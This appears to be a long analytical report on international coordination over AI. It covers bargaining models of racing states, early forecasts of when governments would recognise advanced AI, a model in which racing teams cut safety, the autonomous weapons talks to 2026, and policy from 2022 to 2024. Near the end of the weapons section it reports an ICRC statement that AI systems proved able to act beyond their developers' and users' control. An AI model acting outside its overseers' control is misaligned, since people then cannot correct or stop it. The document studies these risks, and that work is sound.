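Even a country that is certain to lead signs once q is above 0.125. The table covers five years in which two countries both become surer that the technology matters and one pulls ahead. The last two columns show how much the likely leader values avoiding the race. It signs if that value is above 0.5. The other country always values an agreement at least as much.

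| Year | Belief that the technology matters (q) | Likely leader's chance of leading (p) | If the leader gains 6 | If the leader loses 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 55% | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 60% | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 80% | −2.8 | 5.2 |

If the leader gains from the race, agreement is possible only in years 2 and 3. Suppose the countries start negotiating in year 2, as soon as both care enough, and need two years to finish. They are ready to sign in year 4, when the likely leader no longer wants to. To sign in time, they would have had to prepare the agreement before either thought it worth having. If the leader also loses from the race, agreement is possible from the start and remains possible.

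A country that is certain to lead and stands to gain 6 would need compensation of more than 6.5 to sign, including the cost of agreeing. The other country would be willing to pay up to 9.5, so a bargain is possible in principle. But the other country would have to find something worth that much to the leader, and the leader would have to trust it to keep paying.

Overconfidence can also prevent an agreement. If each country is certain that the technology matters and believes it has a 60% chance of leading, avoiding the race is worth only 0.4 to each, and both refuse to sign. Their chances cannot add up to 120%, so at least one of them is wrong. Better information about the race would help here if it showed that the countries were nearly level. More often, such information reveals a leader and makes restraint harder, as it can in a model of AI teams that cut back on safety to win.

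Which fact governments recognise therefore matters as much as when they recognise it. In both versions of the example, governments recognise the technology's importance equally quickly, but the likely leader is still willing to sign in year 5 only if it believes the winner will suffer too.

The example leaves out cheating, additional countries and domestic politics. A country that expects its rival to break the agreement will value it less, and inspections could cost far more than 0.5. With more than two countries, some may stay outside and benefit from the others' restraint, or one of them may win the race while the signatories hold back. If powerful companies or the armed forces would lose by an agreement, a president may reject it even though it would benefit the country. A president may also accept a poor agreement if voters are frightened enough.

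## Early predictions about who would notice AI, and when, 2009 to 2021

In the previous section's hypothetical race, two countries could sign an agreement in time only if they began preparing before either thought one was worth having. From about 2009, a small group of researchers, mostly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, asked whether governments would take advanced AI seriously that early. Few officials were thinking about the question, so the researchers had to argue from history, psychology and simple models.

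### Reasons to expect late recognition

Governments might get almost no warning. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, considered software that is at least as capable as skilled people and designs its own successors, which then design theirs. Several writers expected this "intelligence explosion" to happen too fast for people to deliberate at length or supervise it. The ozone treaty took about six years from the decision to draft a convention to the signing of binding limits. If those writers were right, a government that waited for human-level AI before opening talks could not expect to finish them in time.

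Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that slower progress might not help either. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time.

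Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, and saw only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Two governments also need this kind of common knowledge before either can safely hold back.

He predicted that only a working AGI would have this effect, partly because even the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People can also dispute what each achievement in AI shows. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they could conclude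 that machines had become cleverer or that chess was easier than it looked.

Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had thought about it much. His essay cited a survey of 352 AI researchers, in which some estimated when machines would probably be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every task. The combined forecasts were 121 years for occupations and 44 years for tasks. Readers of the essay suggested another explanation for the gap. The researchers asked about occupations had just dated a series of individual ones, and may have felt obliged to give a later date for all of them.

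He did not expect a shock to fix any of this. He thought institutions incompetent enough to ignore one serious warning would probably mishandle the next, which he called the law of continued failure.

Two inventors' bad guesses are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky conceded that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. He also set a very high standard for an alarm, which was a sign that everyone would accept. An agreement needs only the governments whose consent matters, and they could be convinced while many researchers still disagreed.

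### Reasons to expect timely recognition

Grace (2021) accepted part of this argument. She used the term "fear shame" for people taking fewer precautions because they expect others to judge them for being afraid. A minister who proposes limits on a technology that colleagues regard as science fiction risks being judged in this way. But Grace did not think people were waiting for an alarm, or that alarms work as Yudkowsky supposed. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participants who sat with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing.

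She thought groups usually escape danger by a slower process. In a fire, for example, one person asks whether anyone can smell something, a second thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Embarrassment slows this down but rarely stops it. Her examples include ozone, climate change, and the rules biologists agreed at Asilomar, California, in 1975 for experiments combining DNA from different organisms. In each case a few people worried early and persuaded others, though no single event settled the question.

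Grace may be right about how concern spreads, but her examples are less reassuring about timing. The ozone and climate treaties both took more than a decade to go from the first warning to binding limits. A gradual process could still be too slow for AI if an agreement is only possible for a short time.

Hiroshima is the closest thing to an alarm on Grace's list, but she found it unclear what the equivalent of leaving the building would have been. People respond to alarms in schools and offices because somebody decided in advance what everyone should do. Grace suggested that such decisions are easier to make at a distance, when proposing a cautious rule does not make a person look frightened. Someone who says "I'm not worried about this smoke, but I'll leave if the alarm rings" also risks little embarrassment. A government could similarly make a conditional commitment, which is a promise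 to act if a stated event happens or a stated capability appears later.

The AI company OpenAI had already promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a rival project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. No government had made such a promise when Grace wrote her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*. A reader who replied to the forum version agreed that most dangers have no natural alarm but thought this was bad news, because ways of creating common knowledge take effort to set up and will be missing wherever nobody has made that effort.

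Another reason for optimism was that if AI took over one kind of work after another, employers, trade unions and finance ministries would notice well before systems could do everything. But profits and productivity are mostly evidence of the advantage of AI rather than the shared danger.

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argued that forecasters were generally too gloomy about how people respond to danger. Karl Marx predicted that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert revolution. Others predicted that resources would run out, or that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Schubert thought disaster might well have followed if people had not acted. Forecasters make this mistake partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to change it. They also confuse predictions with warnings, and an alarming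 prediction may succeed as a warning by leading people to prevent what it predicted.

Readers offered counterexamples: diplomats failed to prevent the First World War despite having over a month to do so, and many of the *Titanic*'s lifeboats left partly empty although the ship took more than two and a half hours to sink. Schubert replied that he had claimed only that people sleepwalk into disaster less often than forecasters expect. Neither side could show how often this happens, because nobody had a representative sample of warnings and outcomes. Some of the disasters on the optimistic list might not have happened even if nobody had acted.

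Schubert then listed the conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. A disaster may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less pressing to voters than their immediate concerns. Conflict and free riding may prevent action, and the problem may be technically harder than people thought. He named AGI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. AGI could plausibly meet all the other conditions too, so his general optimism is a weak reason to expect timely action on AI.

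### The search for precedents

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, asked Jonah Sinick to examine how policymakers had handled comparable problems. They set out six criteria for a useful comparison in MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*:

1. The threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience of it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
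4. Preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

| Case | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| Climate change | Too different from AI, mainly because the expected harm is smaller and policymakers are less exposed to it |
| Financial crisis of 2008 | Similar enough to give a small reason for concern |
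| Solar storms that damage power grids | Too small, with expected losses of at most $1.5 trillion over fifty years |
| Eradication of smallpox | Only partly similar, since the disease was ancient and some countries had already eliminated it |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | Perhaps a surprisingly swift response, but in need of further study |
| Cuban missile crisis | Many poor decisions by leaders whose own lives were at risk, again in need of study |
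| Cyberwarfare | Too much disagreement among experts for a quick judgement |

They set climate change aside because they expected most of the harm to fall on poor people in poor countries. A president who ignores climate change will probably be safe, but uncontrolled AI could kill presidents too. They also found few qualified scientists who thought that, by 2100, even an unusually high temperature rise would do much more than start to make some regions uninhabitable. These are good reasons not to treat leaders' neglect of the climate as evidence that they will neglect AI. Climate negotiations can still show how long a treaty takes once governments want one.

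The financial crisis worried Sinick more because people in power failed to prevent it, even though it hurt many of them and nearly everyone else. Senior officials had ignored Brooksley Born, an American regulator who warned about excessive borrowing, and no particular agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick feared the same with AI, since people who think the risk is small may agree that somebody should deal with it without volunteering to do so. He called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will cope.

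MIRI acknowledged that this research was limited. Sinick based his account of the financial crisis on a single book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and summarised only the first hundred pages of a book on ozone. MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about how policymakers would handle AGI.

In 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, published *Preliminary survey of prescient actions*. It looked for efforts to solve a severe and complex problem decades in advance, without broad scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether the effort was working. Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of some twenty leads and scored them out of 10. None scored higher than Leo Szilard's attempts to keep nuclear research secret, at 7.2. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant bacteria scored 7.1.

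Korzekwa found no clear example, though he thought six leads deserved more work. Most people who prepared for a distant danger had some way to learn from mistakes. Officials preparing for Hurricane Katrina, for instance, could study earlier hurricanes. He suggested that people working on AI may also get more feedback than they expect, or that AI may be unusual in offering so little. Ten to twenty hours of research is too little to tell which is right, but the search suggests that an AI agreement made decades ahead would have few precedents, if any.

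### What later events can test

Some of these predictions concern the years before AGI, so people can check them while there is still time to use the answer.

| Prediction | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: no sign short of AGI itself will produce general agreement that AGI is near | Whether prominent researchers still disagree as AI takes on more skilled work |
| Yudkowsky: sceptics will point out that no AI writes computer science papers or holds a truly sensible conversation | Whether sceptics change their minds once AI can do both |
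| Yudkowsky: any general panic will start for a bad reason, such as a Hollywood film, and focus on fairly trivial dangers | What sets off the first wave of public alarm, and what people say they fear |
| Grace: concern will grow step by step, without a decisive event | Whether opinion, laws and budgets change gradually or all at once |
| Schubert: people usually do more to avert a danger than forecasters expect | Whether governments do more about AI than forecasters predicted |

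Governments' actions after 2022 are evidence about several of these predictions, but they cannot settle whether an intelligence explosion will leave time to deliberate, or whether policymakers will handle AGI well once it exists.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

If recognition was likely to come late, it made sense to ask what people could agree beforehand. Shulman (2011) suggested that a race to an intelligence explosion might differ from the race to build nuclear weapons in three ways: a small research lead could produce an enormous military advantage, the research itself carried a high risk of accidental catastrophe, and an arms control treaty would be harder to verify and enforce. The first two differences make an agreement more valuable, although the third makes it harder to reach. The prospect of a decisive lead may also tempt states to pursue very dangerous research.

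*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, applied a veil of uncertainty to AI. While nobody knows which project will succeed first, each can gain from a promise to share the benefits. As success gets closer and one project takes the lead, that project has less and less reason to join such an agreement. But Bostrom also thought a formal worldwide collaboration would be hard to set up before many more people recognised the prospect of superintelligence and could see a route to it.

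He therefore suggested starting with the general principle that anyone who builds superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity. A company could, for example, promise to share any profits above a trillion dollars a year. People might make such a promise early because they give up almost nothing while profits on that scale seem remote. For the same reason, the promise is weak evidence of what they would do if they made that much money.

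In his 2018 research agenda for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe asked how states could avoid an AI race or end one already under way. He listed norms, agreements, treaties and institutions, from least to most formal. Norms can develop without explicit consent, but they are often too crude to control a complicated technology. Treaties can specify what counts as compliance, but governments must first agree to negotiate them.

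Another early essay, *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, called a race between the United States and China a reasonable possibility. This too can be checked against later events, by looking at whether either government speeds up because it fears the other.

It is less certain that rivals agree most easily when they are evenly matched. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the model, when the rewards for coming first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. If so, Bostrom's advice to agree before a leader emerges would suit promises to share the benefits better than pacts like this, which need a leader with something to offer.

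### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI without any agreement between them. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster for everyone.

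A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than taking risks. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1.

| Importance of skill (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
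|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In the middle row, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning when both teams are fully safe. If it cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about five percentage points. But the victories it would have had anyway now carry a 10% risk of disaster, which offsets those five points, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take the risk, because it will probably lose if it stays safe.

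When both teams know both capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between them. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing just under 0.2, and with an enmity of 1 it would prefer a 20% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.9, the chance of disaster would be only 10%.

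In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing every team's capability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing only one's own. With µ at 1 and enmity at one half, the risk is about 42% if both teams know both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With µ at 2, enmity at 1 and no information, the risk rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five.

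These results depend on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it for two states, so that a higher score only improves the odds. How much it improves them depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity. With a lead of 0.5, state 1 wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and more than 99% of the time if m is 10. Armstrong and his co-authors had in effect assumed that m is infinite.

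Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when two racing states learn their own and each other's capabilities, they may discover that one is far ahead and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut safety sharply. The second effect is stronger only if small leads decide the race. Otherwise, it is safer for each state to know both capabilities than only its own. Albert Einstein gave a real example of harmful ignorance in 1947, when he said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

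*Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that the state that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or it is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's system can cause a disaster. In these races, the danger grows as the outcome depends more on the loser's precautions, because each state then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness.

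What inspectors report therefore matters for an agreement on AI. If two countries are nearly level in a race that a small lead would decide, inspections that reveal how capable each country's systems are could make both more reckless if the agreement collapses. Reporting only whether each country is complying would avoid much of that danger.

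## Autonomous weapons talks, 2012 to 2026

While researchers were debating whether governments would notice advanced AI in time, diplomats in Geneva were already discussing one military use of AI, autonomous weapons. Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that such a weapon need not use AI, and that a remotely piloted drone does not count as one. The talks began in 2014, before armies used such weapons widely. Armed forces want these weapons far more than they wanted those banned from Antarctica and outer space, so the talks are a harder test of whether governments can act early.

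### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of a treaty often cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. It is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Governments that join the protocol promise not to use laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, or transfer them to anyone. They may still possess such weapons, and nobody inspects their arsenals. They may also use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or disable an enemy's sensors, even if this accidentally blinds a soldier.

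Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding laser weapons in 1986. By 1995 the United States had prototypes and a Chinese company was offering a portable model for export, but no army relied on them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had spent years telling governments what sudden, incurable blindness would do to soldiers. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind, and the following month governments adopted a protocol banning their use.

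The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that the protocol banning blinding lasers was a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies had other ways to do what a blinding laser did, so they gave up little. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful in many kinds of weapon. For example, a drone that can finish an attack by itself can carry on if an enemy jams the radio link to its pilot. The protocol shows that governments can ban a weapon before armies deploy it, but they have not yet done this with a weapon their generals think they need.

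### From the first campaign to a draft text

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and a coalition called Stop Killer Robots began its campaign in April 2013. CCW members agreed later that year to hold informal meetings, which started in May 2014. By the end of the first meeting, only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Vatican had endorsed a ban.

A group of governmental experts took over in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible for using them. Campaigners hoped that the CCW's December 2021 review conference would open negotiations on a treaty, but governments agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). By then a UN panel had reported that forces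 in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Fortune (2021) cited reports that Azerbaijan and Israel had also used autonomous weapons.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC urged governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Their *Joint call by the UN Secretary General* described new rules as a "preventive measure". A month later the members of the CCW gave the expert group three years, with ten days of meetings a year, to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's work would take up all the time before the deadline without any treaty negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*.

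Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Each autumn its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a resolution, and the full Assembly votes a few weeks later. The committee vote counts below come from UN records and from notices by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, such as *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

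| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163 for | No vote by late November |

These majorities look stronger than they are, because the resolutions asked for little. In 2023 the Assembly requested a report, in 2024 it arranged two days of consultations, and in 2025 it encouraged the expert group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". A government could vote for all three and still oppose a treaty. The United States voted in favour in 2024 and against in 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, attribute the change partly to the new American administration.

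The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates had spent about fifteen hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Fifty countries led by Ireland wanted it to order negotiations on a binding protocol. Under their plan, the expert group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer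 robots'* (2026).

On the first day, Russia objected to the European Union and campaign groups attending as observers, which forced delegates to talk informally. It then demanded changes to parts of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were stalling in bad faith, while the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons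 regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

Both descriptions are fair. The members have committed for the first time to producing an instrument, and the wording allows for a treaty. But any of the 128 members can still block a treaty in 2028, and those that opposed binding rules in 2026, including Russia, the United States and Israel, have not promised to support one.

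### Where governments stand

Russia argues that the existing laws of war are sufficient. The United States wants to leave controls largely to each country, and under President Trump it has become more openly opposed to international rules. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States voted against a related resolution on military AI in 2025 because it saw the resolution as a step towards global governance. The administration also promised American dominance in autonomous weapons in its National Security Strategy that year, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. But American delegates in Geneva mentioned that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control of such weapons that week.

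China's position is less clear. It abstained in the Assembly in 2025, but in November 2026 it was among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. Since 2018, however, it has defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. One of its criteria is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could sign a ban on its own terms and give up almost nothing.

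India voted against the first resolution in 2023 but did not vote against or abstain in 2025. It still has reservations about a general requirement for human control, because it is unclear whether people would have to exercise that control at every stage, from design to deployment and use.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed hardest for a treaty and wanted it within a year. About a hundred countries supported binding rules. Reports differ on France and Germany. Both appear among the fifty countries that called for binding negotiations in October, but Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account based on the Guardian, lists them as opponents of a binding treaty. France was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding rules, which may explain the conflicting reports of its position.

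### What held agreement back

The consensus rule is the obvious obstacle. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority". Since 1995 the members of the CCW have added only one protocol, on clearing up unexploded munitions. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions negotiated treaties outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out in November that countries can agree such a treaty in fifteen months.

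Supporters of a treaty could do the same for autonomous weapons, or use the General Assembly. Either route would be faster because it would go ahead without the countries that make most of the weapons. A treaty can still influence countries that do not join it. The United States never joined the landmine ban, yet it gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. But Russia never joined either, and several countries have since left the ban, including Poland, Finland and the Baltic states, which fear a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would put its neighbours under the same pressure.

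Governments also disagree about what they would be regulating. Bruun and colleagues describe two disputes from 2025:

- China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition. Most others wanted to remove it, because a weapon that only wounds people or destroys equipment might otherwise escape the rules.
- India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target themselves. Without "identify", they feared, the rules might extend to ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Britain and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

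The choice of definition matters to governments because each knows which of its own weapons a given definition would cover. Governments agree more on the structure of an instrument. Many would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest, although they have not settled which weapons belong in each group.

Verification would be difficult under any of these definitions. Suppose a drone's software finds a target, shows it to an operator and waits for approval. A programmer could remove the approval step without changing anything visible from outside. An inspector would have to read the code, which would also reveal how the drone recognises targets and therefore how to fool it. Even after an inspection, the army could install a new version the next day. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets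 in other arms races, but it is unusually severe here.

Watching how armies use the weapons is easier, but still unreliable. Public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a particular attack. A treaty could require armies to keep records of who approved each strike, but an army that had broken the rules could forge its records.

The blinding laser protocol has no inspections, but governments accepted it because they had little reason to cheat. They have more reason to cheat on limits for autonomous weapons. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. A government that restrains its own forces may face a less scrupulous enemy that has not. The United States and China had both just declined to sign a declaration on military AI,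 even though such declarations are not binding.

Meanwhile the weapons have spread. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes the war in Ukraine as a laboratory for increasingly autonomous systems, and both sides have used AI to help drones find and attack targets. The ICRC wrote in August 2026, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, that autonomous weapons were already a reality. WGCU reported in November that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, and that some experts thought fully autonomous ones were months away. The ICRC and WGCU accounts probably differ partly because they define autonomous weapons differently. Warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically since about 1980, so under a broad enough definition it was too late for a purely preventive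 ban before the talks began.

### Who recognised the danger, and when

The decision to write an instrument on autonomous weapons came fourteen years after Human Rights Watch's first report on them. Campaigners and smaller countries recognised the danger early, but a treaty that restrains the main military powers needs the consent of Russia and the United States. Neither has yet treated the danger as a reason to accept binding limits.

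The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, within days of the Human Rights Watch report. The directive required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American military therefore recognised the importance of autonomy as early as the campaigners did, but it wrote rules for using the weapons instead of seeking an agreement to limit them.

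Support for a treaty also grew too late, when the military powers already had more to lose from one. Five states endorsed a ban in 2014, when hardly any army depended on autonomy. By September 2025, 42 members of the CCW said they were ready to negotiate, and about a hundred countries wanted binding rules in November 2026. The war in Ukraine helped persuade many governments that the danger was real, but it also showed generals how useful such weapons could be. An early treaty might have been possible if it had covered only weapons that no army yet wanted, as the blinding laser protocol nearly did. It is doubtful that such a treaty would have restrained the drones of the 2020s.

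The military powers may also be right that most of the harm will fall on other people. An army with good autonomous weapons can expect its enemies and nearby civilians to suffer more than its own soldiers, so recognising the danger gives it little reason to accept limits. The United States and China did agree in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, where a machine's mistake could destroy both countries. Cheap autonomous drones in the hands of terrorists would threaten powerful countries too, as human rights groups warn, but so far that risk has not outweighed the military advantage for them.

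After the conference, the ICRC gave a different reason for urgency. It said concern about autonomous weapons had grown during 2026 as AI systems proved able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). An army has more reason to fear a weapon it cannot control than one that threatens only its enemies. If military leaders come to share the ICRC's concern, the talks due to finish in 2028 could go better than those of 2026.

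## Governments from ChatGPT to the India summit, 2022 to early 2026

While diplomats in Geneva argued about autonomous weapons, few heads of government gave much thought to advanced AI more broadly. Ian Bremmer, who runs a political risk consultancy, wrote for GZERO Media in 2023 that every world leader he met now raised AI, whereas none had a year earlier. Most of the change followed OpenAI's release of its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. The American government had acted on AI several weeks earlier, for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

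### The chip controls of October 2022

The most advanced AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by American companies. For years the United States had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in such technology. In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said this was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

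Binding rules followed on 7 October, and Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) linked them to Sullivan's speech. Companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making advanced ones. The rules also covered some chips made by foreign companies, and Americans needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories. Chinese-owned factories seeking equipment for the most advanced types of chip could expect to be refused.

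The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), saying that China was using such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens, and that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The announcement does not mention the risk of people losing control of an AI system. The United States had therefore changed its law because of AI before ChatGPT existed, but it saw AI as an advantage to protect, not as a shared danger.

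### Alarm in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No laboratory stopped. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined prominent researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

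Politicians responded quickly. Britain gave a new taskforce £100 million to study advanced models, and its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited other governments to a summit on AI safety. In October Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which both China and the United States endorsed, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through misuse or failures of control. The governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on these risks, mainly through existing bodies and later summits. They accepted no limits, deadlines or inspections. A smaller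 group, without China, also backed government testing of new models.

Two weeks later Biden met Xi Jinping at Woodside in California. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) mentioned AI in one sentence, which said the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced systems through government talks. It also said the United States would continue to prevent others from using American technology against it. Washington had tightened the chip controls four weeks earlier. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced the talks without mentioning risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a "modest deliverable". The two governments had promised to meet but had not said who would attend or what they would discuss.

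### Why the Geneva talks stalled

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI, and the two sides published separate accounts. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). According to the Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs, China objected sternly to American restrictions and asked for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Neither side reported any agreement beyond the general point that AI brings opportunities and risks.

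Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates treated worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan later said Beijing regards any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

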